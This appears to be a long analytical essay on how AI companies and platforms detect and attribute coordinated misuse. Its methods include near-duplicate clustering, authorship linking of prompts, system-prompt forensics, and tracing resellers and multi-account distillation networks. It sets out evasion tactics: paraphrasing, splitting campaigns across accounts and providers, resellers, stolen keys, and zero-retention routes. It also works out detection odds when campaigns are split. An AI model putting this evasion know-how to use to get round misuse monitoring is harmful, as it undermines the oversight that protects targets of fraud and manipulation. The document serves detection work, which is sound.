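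Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar AI-written texts are outside a simulation in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two companies' models, asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Similar phrases in two product descriptions may therefore mean only that both sellers used AI.

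Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low because such answers don't even share a topic. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Neither study collected answers from people, so how much of it is specific to AI is unknown.

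For clustering, the objection makes matters worse. If a fifth or more of the answers with different ideas pass a threshold of 0.8, software using that threshold would link the texts of strangers who had merely asked for the same kind of thing. (The Telegram researchers' threshold of 0.85 is not directly comparable, because they used a different embedding model.)

### Varied outputs from a fixed prompt

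The Telegram test measured how well software could group published posts, not prompts, so its results apply more to a platform or an outside researcher than to an AI company.

An AI company might have detected the same campaigns much more easily from the prompts. Every post in a paraphrased campaign was a rewording of one original text, which someone had to give the model. The company running the model would presumably have received that text repeatedly, and could have linked the requests by matching the wording of the prompts, even though the outputs differed. This is an inference from the study's design, since the researchers did not release their prompts or try to cluster them.

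Nearly identical prompts can produce outputs that share very little text. Suppose an operator generates reviews from a 200-word template and changes only a five-word description of the speaker in the middle. Two such prompts share 191 of their 205 distinct three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.93, but the two reviews might have no three-word shingle in common.

Prompts can also contain instructions that readers of the output never see. OpenAI found that the operators who criticised American tariffs told the model to leave China's leader, Xi Jinping, out of their cartoons and include only President Trump. Finding the same instruction in several accounts' prompts would help link them, because few ordinary users would think to add it.

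OpenAI reported that the operators of a campaign promoting the International Burke Institute wrote their prompts in Russian but generated most of their comments in English, for posting on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They also told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. If it did so, the platforms received text without those clues, while OpenAI had the Russian prompts and the request to hide the operators' origin.

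Instead of reusing a fixed prompt, however, an operator may write each request from scratch or have a model paraphrase the prompts too. The company then faces the same difficulty with prompts that a platform faces with posts. A company may also have too few prompts to cluster. In the Rybar case, a single prompt produced all seven tweets, so there was no second prompt to compare it with. OpenAI made the connection by searching for the exact outputs online, and found that four Telegram posts by four different channels also matched one batch of comments. The search worked because whoever posted the texts had not reworded them.

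The company also cannot see messages the operator generates with a model on the operator's own computers. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help editing status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI, the reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of locally installed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The related posts OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its own models, and it learned of the operation only because the user asked for help editing the reports.

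### How much coordinated activity is still crude?

Operators can easily paraphrase their messages, but many still don't. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's software had classified as Japanese. These included posts from many accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. The researchers called an account coordinated if at least half its posts used wordings that several accounts had posted and at least one of them had posted repeatedly. They found 734,173 such accounts, with about 495 million posts.

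The posts had about 545,000 distinct wordings, but the 5,000 most common made up 98 per cent of the posts. Half the accounts were active for less than two days. By the time of the study, X had suspended 97 per cent of the accounts, compared with 22 per cent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. Suspension doesn't prove coordination, but a gap that large suggests that the method mostly found accounts that X also objected to.

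Offers of easy money made up about 23 per cent of the posts and political claims only 0.038 per cent. Much of the rest was good wishes, everyday remarks and fragments with no clear message.

Even these accounts varied their text by adding emoji and other decoration. The most common wording, roughly "an opportunity to make money", appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, user names and spaces. This simple cleaning revealed the repetition without embeddings.

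During a surge in mid-2025, the accounts also replaced individual texts from month to month, but many of the new ones still contained the Chinese word for "opportunity". Matching whole texts would have split this family into separate clusters. The shared word links the texts, but it doesn't establish that one operator was responsible for all of them.

Ichikawa and colleagues point out that their method finds only repeated text, so a campaign that paraphrased every post would not appear in their data. They found that crude automation is still very common in one part of X, but they can't tell what share of all coordinated activity is crude. They also excluded campaigns written mainly in Japanese.

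Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, reached a similar result with a wider set of signals. In 4.5 million posts, almost all from late 2023, they found 11 coordinated groups, with 541 accounts in total, that relied mainly on reposting and copying text. Their method looked for accounts that shared the same words, links, hashtags, images or reposted sources, and kept only the strongest similarities. It too was more likely to find campaigns that copied text than campaigns that paraphrased it. The data also come from a time when language models were less capable and less widely used.

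*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams using Reddit data, reports that more than 95 per cent of the scams in its dataset resemble one another in meaning but not in sentence structure, so matching near-identical wording would leave most of them ungrouped. The variation doesn't have to come from AI, since human scammers adapt their scripts too, and ready-made kits let many small groups run their own versions of the same scam.

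## Can writing habits link accounts when the messages differ?

Writing habits can link some accounts whose messages share little wording, but they are usually weaker evidence than near-duplicate text, and how well they work depends heavily on what people write about. In a test on real prompts, software traced at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of programmers and for at most about 10 per cent of people on a general chat service.

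Comparing writing habits is meant to show whether the same person wrote two texts, even when the texts are not near-duplicates. If an employee of the review agency also asks for a logo and help with a customs form, those prompts have nothing in common with the drill template except their author.

Researchers most often test authorship software by having it pick a text's author from a list of candidates, using samples of each person's writing. Investigators of misuse seldom have such a list, so their task is closer to authorship clustering, in which software sorts anonymous texts into one group per author. Clustering is harder, and fewer studies have tried it on prompts.

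### Why topic gets in the way

People return to the same subjects, so a program that seems to recognise authors may really be recognising topics. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained neural networks to tell whether two Reddit comments had the same author. One network had an AUC of 0.79 when the comments by different authors came from anywhere in the sample, but only 0.58, barely above chance, when they came from the same conversation. Training a network on pairs from the same conversation raised the AUC on this harder test to 0.69.

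The harder test is more relevant to misuse, because the agency's employee and the marketing student both ask for a review of the same drill, and only their writing style could tell them apart.

Ignoring the obvious topic words doesn't fully remove the influence of topic. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) describes a study of two Greek journalists in which four of ten common function words (words like "the" and "of") varied with the subject. When the researchers kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, software could no longer tell articles about culture from articles about politics, but it still picked the right author 93 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, although the software had only two authors to choose between.

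Large language models also use topic to identify authors. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 who had written 34 recent papers on computational linguistics. It named at least one co-author for 76 per cent of them when given the full text, and for 53 per cent when given only the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem.

Rewriting a text can show how much of a match comes from style. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), researchers had an AI assistant heavily rewrite texts by known authors. For personal blogs, the share that software matched to the right author fell from 81.5 to 15 per cent. For news articles by Reuters journalists, each of whom covers a fixed subject, it fell only from 71 to 70 per cent. The rewriting presumably removed the journalists' style too, but the software could still match them by subject.

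Nobody has a clean way to separate writing style from topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) calls this a "longstanding and possibly insurmountable problem", although its experiments suggest that models trained to recognise authors do learn some stylistic features. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which draws on 40,000 authors, reports that its model does worse on Reddit communities absent from its training data and may still partly encode topic or community.

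Prompts are also short, which makes style harder to measure. Wang cites a German benchmark in which the F score for deciding whether two texts share an author rises from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. Several short texts can substitute for one long one. In *PersonalBench* (2026), software that compared one blog post with another had an AUC of 0.76, and combining five posts per author raised it to 0.96.

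### PromptAnonBench: finding people by their prompts

Some services remove names and network addresses from prompts before passing them to an AI company. Pham and colleagues built PromptAnonBench, published in September 2026, to test whether the company could still work out who had sent the prompts.

The benchmark has over 175,000 conversations from more than 25,000 users. Nearly all the conversations come from WildChat, where the user writes only 45 words in the median conversation. The other 3,989 come from SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between 146 programmers and AI coding agents.

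Pham and colleagues sorted each collection by date and treated the newest quarter as anonymous. The hypothetical company knew who had written some or all of the older conversations. Software converted the user's side of each conversation into an embedding, then matched each anonymous conversation to the nearest older one. It attributed both to the same person unless the match was too weak, in which case it classified the author as unknown.

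The researchers report two rates. The detection and identification rate is the share of known users for whom the software traced at least one conversation correctly. The false acceptance rate is the share of strangers for whom it wrongly assigned at least one conversation to a known user.

At a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent, the best methods identified about 50 to 75 per cent of the programmers and up to about 10 per cent of the WildChat users. Random guessing identified at most 5 per cent of the programmers and 1 per cent of the WildChat users. There were only about 30 known users among the programmers, so the methods identified roughly 15 to 22 of them.

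Counting a person as identified after one correct match overstates how well the method would link all of that person's conversations. Suppose software has a 5 per cent chance of tracing any one conversation, independently of the others. It then has a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁷) of tracing at least one of a user's 27 conversations, but it will miss nearly all the rest. For a user with seven conversations, the chance of tracing at least one is 30 per cent.

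The false acceptance rate matters just as much. If 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers used the anonymising service, an investigator working at the WildChat rates would correctly match about 100 of the known users and wrongly match about 100 of the strangers, and couldn't tell from the combined list which matches were correct.

Programmers were probably easier to find because they work on the same project for weeks. Even after the researchers removed file paths, web links and the names of users and code repositories, two conversations about the same unusual program still resemble each other. There were also far fewer programmers to choose between, and each had about four times as many conversations. Older records generally worked less well, and having more of them didn't reliably help because they also added candidates.

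#### Grouping conversations by author

Pham and colleagues also used software to group the anonymous conversations without matching them to known users. This produced the BCubed F scores of about 0.4 to 0.6 given earlier.

Very different kinds of error can produce the same F score. Precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.35 gives an F of 0.50, and so does precision of 0.35 with recall of 0.9. In the first case the software would find small groups that an investigator could mostly trust, whereas in the second it would find nearly all of each person's conversations, mixed with about twice as many by other people. The researchers show precision and recall only as points on a graph, without a table of values, so readers can't tell from the published F scores alone whether the clusters would be safe to act on.

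#### What rewriting did

The researchers then rewrote the anonymous prompts to see whether this would protect the people who wrote them. One tool made every prompt formal and put it in the active voice. Another replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capital letters. Neither tool meaningfully changed how many people the software identified.

The counting method partly explains this result, because a rewriting tool has to hide all of a user's conversations, while the software needs only one match. But the result also fits the Reuters experiment, since these tools change how a person writes but not the subject.

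A more extreme tool replaced words one by one. An AI judge rated 53 per cent of the rewritten coding conversations unusable, and the researchers call the tool's output completely unintelligible. The software still identified about 40 to 50 per cent of the programmers at the same false acceptance rate.

Pham and colleagues also designed their own defence, which disguises the topic instead. It adds a message at the end of a conversation to make the conversation's embedding reflect a different subject, such as beekeeping. This damaged the clusters more than any other defence, but it didn't meaningfully reduce the share of people identified. The researchers admit that a company that knew about the trick could look for the extra message.

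### PromptPrint: habits in single prompts

Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, reached a different conclusion about rewriting. They took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. The prompts had a median length of 98 characters. In each round, they trained software on 16 prompts from each of about 830 users, then used it to identify who had written new ones. It was correct 64.2 per cent of the time.

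Word choice mattered more than meaning. TF-IDF on single words and pairs of words alone scored 63.0 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for embeddings. Replacing some adjectives and adverbs with synonyms had almost no effect, but having a model paraphrase the whole prompt reduced the combined system's score to 42.9 per cent.

The two studies measured different things. Patel and colleagues scored each prompt separately, so every prompt disguised by paraphrasing lowered the result. They also used only the first message of each conversation, which gives less information about the topic.

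Part of PromptPrint's 64 per cent may come from ordinary near-duplicate matching, because someone who sends one template twenty times is very easy to recognise. Patel and colleagues chose the users with the most prompts, and they describe filters for language, length and content but none for repeats. By contrast, when conversations from different WildChat users had the same first or last 50 characters, Pham and colleagues found that most came from bots and removed them all. When the matching conversations came from one user, they kept only the two earliest.

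The system was much worse when the author might be a stranger. At one threshold, its best version wrongly rejected 38 per cent of known users' prompts and accepted 38 per cent of strangers' prompts. With a stricter threshold that accepted only 1 per cent of strangers' prompts, it recognised 17 per cent of known users' prompts.

Style on its own did badly. Using ten measures such as word length, punctuation and the share of nouns, the software chose the right user 25 per cent of the time. Patel and colleagues nevertheless argue that people's styles are highly distinctive, because the similarity scores of known users and strangers were far apart. They measured the gap as

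d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(½(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores of the two groups and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. For style, d′ was 0.95, the highest of any method before paraphrasing. But the formula ignores which group scored higher, and the AUC was only 0.28, so the strangers usually scored higher than the genuine users. This probably happened because each stranger's score was the best of about 830 comparisons, while a genuine user's score came from one. The large gap is therefore poor evidence that people have a recognisable style.

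### What carries over to organised misuse

PromptAnonBench leaves out the evidence that a misuse investigator would most want. If sixty accounts on sixty connections had sent the drill template with the same opening words, the researchers' cleaning rule would have deleted all sixty conversations before the test began. The rule makes sense for a privacy study, but it means that the scores apply only to the conversations left after the easiest ones to link were removed.

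The labels are also unreliable for identifying operators. WildChat has no account names, so Pham and colleagues treated each combination of network address, browser type and language setting as one person. An operator who used sixty connections would count as sixty people. If the software grouped all their conversations, as an investigator would want, the benchmark would score it as a mistake.

Most of the people in these studies had no reason to disguise the links between their conversations, but operators often do. According to *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), vendors on darknet markets often adopt several aliases or move between platforms to evade detection. An operator who knew about authorship software could give each account a different subject, or have a model write the prompts.

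Accounts that send few messages are also harder to link by writing habits. Among all 1,034 users, PromptPrint's word-based method identified the right one 62 per cent of the time with 20 prompts per user, but only 39 per cent with five. The sixty drill accounts sent one prompt each, so there would be no history to learn from.

The methods seem better suited to recognising a banned user who returns to the same work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested something similar by splitting Reddit users' histories into two parts, a year apart. Language models summarised each part, searched for similar summaries and judged which pairs came from the same user. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of proposed matches were correct, the system linked about a third of the users.

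A second test by Lermen and colleagues shows how much linking accounts depends on content. Their system tried to match users' posts in Reddit's main film community with their posts in smaller ones, based on what they had written about films. At 99 per cent precision, it linked only 2.8 per cent of users. At 90 per cent precision, it linked 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

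An operator's fake personas might not share any such details. Every user in both tests also had a match, whereas a new account rarely has one on a company's list of banned accounts.

Even a correct match identifies only the writer, who may not be the operator. If five employees write an agency's prompts, perfect authorship clustering will split that one operator into five clusters. If one of those employees also freelances for a competitor, that employee's cluster will contain prompts from two operators.

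### Comparing bots by their hidden instructions

Social platforms see the model's outputs, which may not preserve the operator's writing habits. In *PersonalBench*, a language model tried to write in the style of 50 bloggers. On average, its texts were less similar to the target blogger's writing (about 0.5) than posts by two different bloggers were to each other (0.63).

The operator's instructions may still leave traces. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, which users normally can't see. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tested whether software could tell from conversation alone that two chatbots had the same system prompt.

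The researchers generated 240,000 conversations using six models, 40 system prompts and 70 topics. A "detective" model chatted normally with each bot. A neural network then read the bot's side of two conversations together and estimated the probability that both came from the same configuration. The researchers trained the network on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. Both conversations in a pair covered the same topic and came from the same model, so the network couldn't use differences in topic or model to tell them apart.

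The AUC was 0.77 when comparing one pair of conversations and 0.94 when comparing 50 conversations with each bot. Having another model paraphrase every reply reduced the AUC by about 0.10, but comparing ten pairs brought it back to 0.94. White and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies more on what a bot talks about than on its style.

A model wrote the five test prompts, which described general manners such as being tactful and diplomatic. The test therefore provides little evidence about the longer, more specific instructions a scammer might use. Specific instructions could well be easier to recognise.

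Even with a high AUC, the method can again produce many false links. With 50 conversations per bot and the standard threshold, the network found 99 per cent of the true matches, but 37 per cent of the matches it reported were wrong. A stricter threshold reduces false links, but the paper's tables give inconsistent figures for how well it works. In one table, the network finds 90 per cent of true matches and wrongly links 1 per cent of unrelated bots, while in another it finds 76 per cent and wrongly links 7 per cent.

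Comparing 100 unrelated bots would mean checking 4,950 pairs. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 50 false links, and a rate of 7 per cent about 350. If the 350 links were spread at random, grouping the bots by connected components would put nearly all of them in one cluster.

White and colleagues also tried the method on real services. For five airlines' chatbots, with the airlines' names removed and the flight details changed, the AUC was 0.87 using a short passage from each conversation and 0.93 after combining the results from many passages. For suspected scammers who had contacted a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social or WhatsApp, the AUC was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 when the researchers removed messages that appeared in both conversations. An investigator would keep those messages, because near-duplicate clustering relies on repeated scripts.

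In the scam test, a correct match meant that both conversations came from the same contacting identity. The test therefore didn't measure whether the method can link different accounts run by one group, which is the harder problem.

A company that runs the model can usually read the system prompt and compare the wording directly, so the method is mainly useful to platforms and outside researchers. White and colleagues treat a shared system prompt and model as a good proxy for the same criminal organisation. That seems too strong, because two gangs that bought the same scam kit could have identical system prompts, and one gang could write separate prompts for its romance and investment scams.

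## What do multiple accounts and resold access do to the clusters?

An operator who spreads messages over many accounts can evade checks on single accounts, but software that compares messages across accounts can still find the messages. When a reseller's customers share accounts, payment cards and network addresses, investigators who link accounts by these signals will put unrelated customers in the same cluster.

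### What extra accounts change

A limit on each account's volume is easy to evade, because 1,000 requests spread over 200 accounts come to only five each.

Suppose instead that a company clusters a random 1 per cent of all conversations, whichever accounts they come from, and an analyst notices any campaign with at least five messages in the sample. The number of sampled messages roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If the average number is λ, the chance of getting at least five is

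P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

| Messages in the campaign | Average number sampled (λ) | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 500 | 5 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 97% |

The number of accounts doesn't appear in the formula, so the campaign of 1,000 messages has a 97 per cent chance of being noticed whether it uses ten accounts or 200. A smaller campaign is harder to notice. To have about the same chance with 50 messages, the company would need to sample one conversation in five, which means processing twenty times as much text.

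These figures apply when the software puts all the sampled messages in one cluster. If paraphrasing splits the 1,000 messages into two clusters of 500, the chance of noticing at least one cluster is 81 per cent.

Using several AI companies hides a campaign much better. If the operator splits the 1,000 messages equally among four companies that each sample 1 per cent, each company has an 11 per cent chance of noticing the campaign, and the chance that at least one does is 37 per cent. With ten companies, the chance that at least one notices falls to about 4 per cent.

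### Thousands of accounts with one purpose

In 2026 Anthropic described several networks of thousands of accounts that it believes rival companies used for distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids rivals to distil Claude, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven, adding Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

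The table shows how busy the average account was in four of the campaigns, using Anthropic's September figures.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Busiest day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

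A simple limit on volume might catch Alibaba's accounts, but it would probably miss Moonshot's, because many ordinary customers send more than six requests a day.

Anthropic found that Alibaba's requests also shared wording, because Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each one. Comparing whole requests could still miss the link because the tasks differed, but an analyst who had isolated the prompt would find it in every request by measuring containment.

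In an example from the February post, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. The prompt would mean little by itself, but according to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Estimates of a network's size can change a lot. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in a June letter of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. In September, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic doesn't reconcile the two counts. Traffic after the letter could explain the increase, but Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

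### One reseller with many customers

Resellers can offer cheap access because they often don't pay full price themselves. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes two main ways they get it. Some register fake accounts in bulk to collect free trials and credits, and others steal paying customers' login tokens or access keys. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against both. One service, Poison Claude, accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

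A reseller might have 900 customers who each send 60 requests, and pass each request through one of 100 accounts chosen at random. If the review agency were a customer, its 60 drill prompts would land on about 45 accounts, which would also carry more than 24,000 requests from other customers.

Any two customers would share about 20 of their 45 accounts. The overlap formula that Pathak and colleagues applied to spam would give about 45 per cent, close to the 48 per cent they measured between two campaigns sent from many of the same machines. But here the overlap shows only that both customers bought access from the same reseller.

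The wording of the prompts is more useful in this example because all sixty drill prompts share a template and would still form one cluster. The investigator would then have to avoid attributing everything else on those 45 accounts to the agency.

Anthropic encountered this problem while investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The application was drafted on an account that someone had opened with a random email address shortly before using it. Logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had drafted the whole application in about an hour. An investigator who assumed the account had only one user would have attributed everyone's work to that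 customer, and could have grouped them with the users of the banned accounts because of the shared proxies.

The same thing can happen with large companies. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts and used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards as cover. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, where some accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Grouping accounts by shared infrastructure could therefore have put three competing companies in one cluster. The fixed prompt could have separated Alibaba's requests from the others and connected its two pools, if Alibaba kept using it. Anthropic doesn't say how it told the companies apart.

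Resellers also weaken other evidence of coordination. In the February case, Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was balancing the load between them. A reseller that rotates requests among its own accounts could produce all three signs for every customer. The request metadata that led Anthropic to individual DeepSeek researchers was better evidence of who was using the accounts. In another case, one reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

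When a reseller uses a stolen key, its customers' requests also get mixed with those of the key's owner. The same mixing can happen without a reseller. Anthropic describes attackers who stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked only at the account would have blamed the company for those attacks.

### When the operator is also an intermediary

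According to Anthropic, when people asked Moonshot's model, Kimi, a question, Moonshot sometimes secretly forwarded it to Claude through a network of resold accounts. Moonshot then showed Claude's answers to its customers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

Comparing the text of these requests would have revealed little about Moonshot, unless Moonshot had added standard wording, because the customers wanted different things. One was analysing surveillance footage of a single individual from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic thinks this person probably had ties to the Chinese military. Moonshot operated the relay, but not necessarily the surveillance. The person analysing the footage thought the request was going to Kimi.

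A reseller can also belong to the company that wants the outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect its customers' exchanges for training. The choice of models seems weak evidence, since any reseller in China might specialise in models that its customers can't buy directly. The service's link to MiniMax matters much more, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that link.

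SenseTime bought some of its training material from vendors who had recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. Clustering those prompts could not lead to SenseTime, because ordinary users wrote them for their own purposes before SenseTime acquired the transcripts. Anthropic also found that SenseTime had used Claude to build its distillation software, which gave investigators a more direct link to the company.

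### How the accused companies responded

The accused companies have said little in public about this evidence. After the September report, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) wrote in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that, according to Bloomberg, Moonshot had declined to comment and DeepSeek had not answered an enquiry made outside office hours. In June, Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

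Tian Feng, the expert quoted in that article, called Anthropic's allegations an attempt to curb China's progress. Tian used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

China's commerce ministry rejected similar US government accusations as groundless on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing distillation as a common and neutral technique. This bears on whether distillation is acceptable, not on who controlled the accounts.

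Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned all seven companies and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot to find out whether their users' data had reached Anthropic, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). When Stan wrote, the regulator had announced no findings, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly.

Outsiders can't check most of the attributions, because Anthropic has published its conclusions and total counts without the underlying account records. It also competes with the companies it accuses. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, as calling the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry". So even if an investigator correctly links a thousand accounts, their prompts may not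 show what the operator planned to do with the answers.

### Why companies pursue whole networks

Resellers can quickly replace banned accounts. In one month, Kirk recorded more than 105,000 attempts from 251 network addresses to sign up for a single AI video company's free trial. Anthropic describes reseller networks with no single point of failure, in which a new account replaces each banned one.

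For this reason, Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious reseller accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them individually. It can then act against all the accounts the organisation uses. This also makes it harder for the operator to ban-test its methods by watching which accounts stay active.

Attribution doesn't keep operators out for long, though. Alibaba had a second pool ready when it lost the first. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

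Companies don't always need to identify the operator to limit a campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce the reasoning ability of Gemini, Google's model, in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign as it happened and limited what it could obtain. Google doesn't give the number of accounts or name an operator, and it says such attempts come from researchers and private companies around the world.

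Identity checks can also help when a company can't tell a reseller's customers apart. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are if it suspects unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that don't. This may stop the reseller without revealing who its customers were.

### What companies gain by sharing evidence

When an operator divides a campaign among competing companies, they can recover some of their ability to detect it by sharing data. If the four companies in the earlier example combined their 1 per cent samples, they would have ten of the campaign's messages on average and a 97 per cent chance of noticing it. They could compare MinHash signatures instead of exchanging full prompts, as long as they all used the same hash functions.

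In practice, companies have described sharing narrower evidence. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as network addresses, with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Industry partners who had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own services also confirmed some of its February attributions. Such confirmation is useful because a second company may hold different account records, but it adds less if both companies rely on the same indicator.

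Comparing prompts across companies would have been less useful against GTG-15001, Anthropic's label for a network of more than 20 dating apps. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media.

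Claude handled the personas' conversations. Another company's small model suggested replies for the hired workers and rated the attractiveness of faces, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures. Because each model was used for different tasks, the companies running them would have found few near-duplicate prompts by comparing their records.

Anthropic had trouble seeing the fraud even though it had all the conversations. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed how the studio made money or deceived its users. Grouping the conversations by persona could have split the operation into thousands of clusters, while grouping them by subject could have merged it with honest companion apps.

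The shared infrastructure was more distinctive. Anthropic identified a proxy in the United States that carried the operation's requests, a server the apps shared, and accounts belonging to the studio's employees. Most of the studio's other accounts came through Chinese resellers. Anthropic gave the relevant findings to the other AI companies, and told Apple and Google how the studio had varied its apps' code to get past the app stores' similarity checks.

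A company may also come across evidence about a competitor's service. Anthropic says Zhipu collected answers from another American company's best model and had Claude grade them. Anthropic could therefore see part of a campaign directed mainly at the other company.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company labels a reseller's address as belonging to the review agency, every company that receives the label may link the reseller's other customers to the agency. Recipients need to know whether an indicator identifies an operator or a service that many operators use.

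### What accounts without stored text hide

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts and outputs after answering. Customers may want this for good reasons, such as protecting confidential documents. But investigators can't later cluster text the company hasn't kept. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but only in isolation.

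The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide its customers' requests. Anthropic began its investigation after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The developers also had accounts outside the protected service, where they used Claude to build the platform and described the scientists as customers. Anthropic could not have gotten this evidence from the scientists' own requests.

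After the bans, the developers changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, while its customers continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data. Anthropic therefore couldn't see the questions that went elsewhere, and it had no lasting record of those that still reached Claude through the partners. If its agreements allowed it, a company could store a short signature of each prompt and use it to count near-duplicates, but an investigator couldn't learn from the signatures what the customers had asked for.

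## When do similar messages come from different operators?

Similar messages come from different operators when those operators rent the same tool, buy the same script, download the same software or copy the same form letter. Clustering can show that messages have a common source, but a source can have any number of users. (Telegram channels that relay the same news agencies and customers who share a reseller raise the same problem.)

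The best test of the method comes from 2017, when researchers clustered 22 million public comments on American internet regulation. Investigators later used upload records and subpoenas to find out who had produced many of them.

### Rented tools

Cutwail, the botnet on which the BotMagnifier researchers tested their program, was a rental business. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, analyses data obtained from 16 Cutwail servers in 2010 with the help of hosting companies.

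Clients of the Cutwail botnet paid for access to a web page where they wrote their own emails. They could insert macros, placeholders that each infected computer filled with different content so that the emails varied. Cutwail also provided a support team, a dictionary of 71,377 entries for inventing names, and a check against a common spam filter so that clients could adjust each draft until it passed. On a forum for spammers, a botnet that could send 100 million emails a day cost about $10,000 a month to rent.

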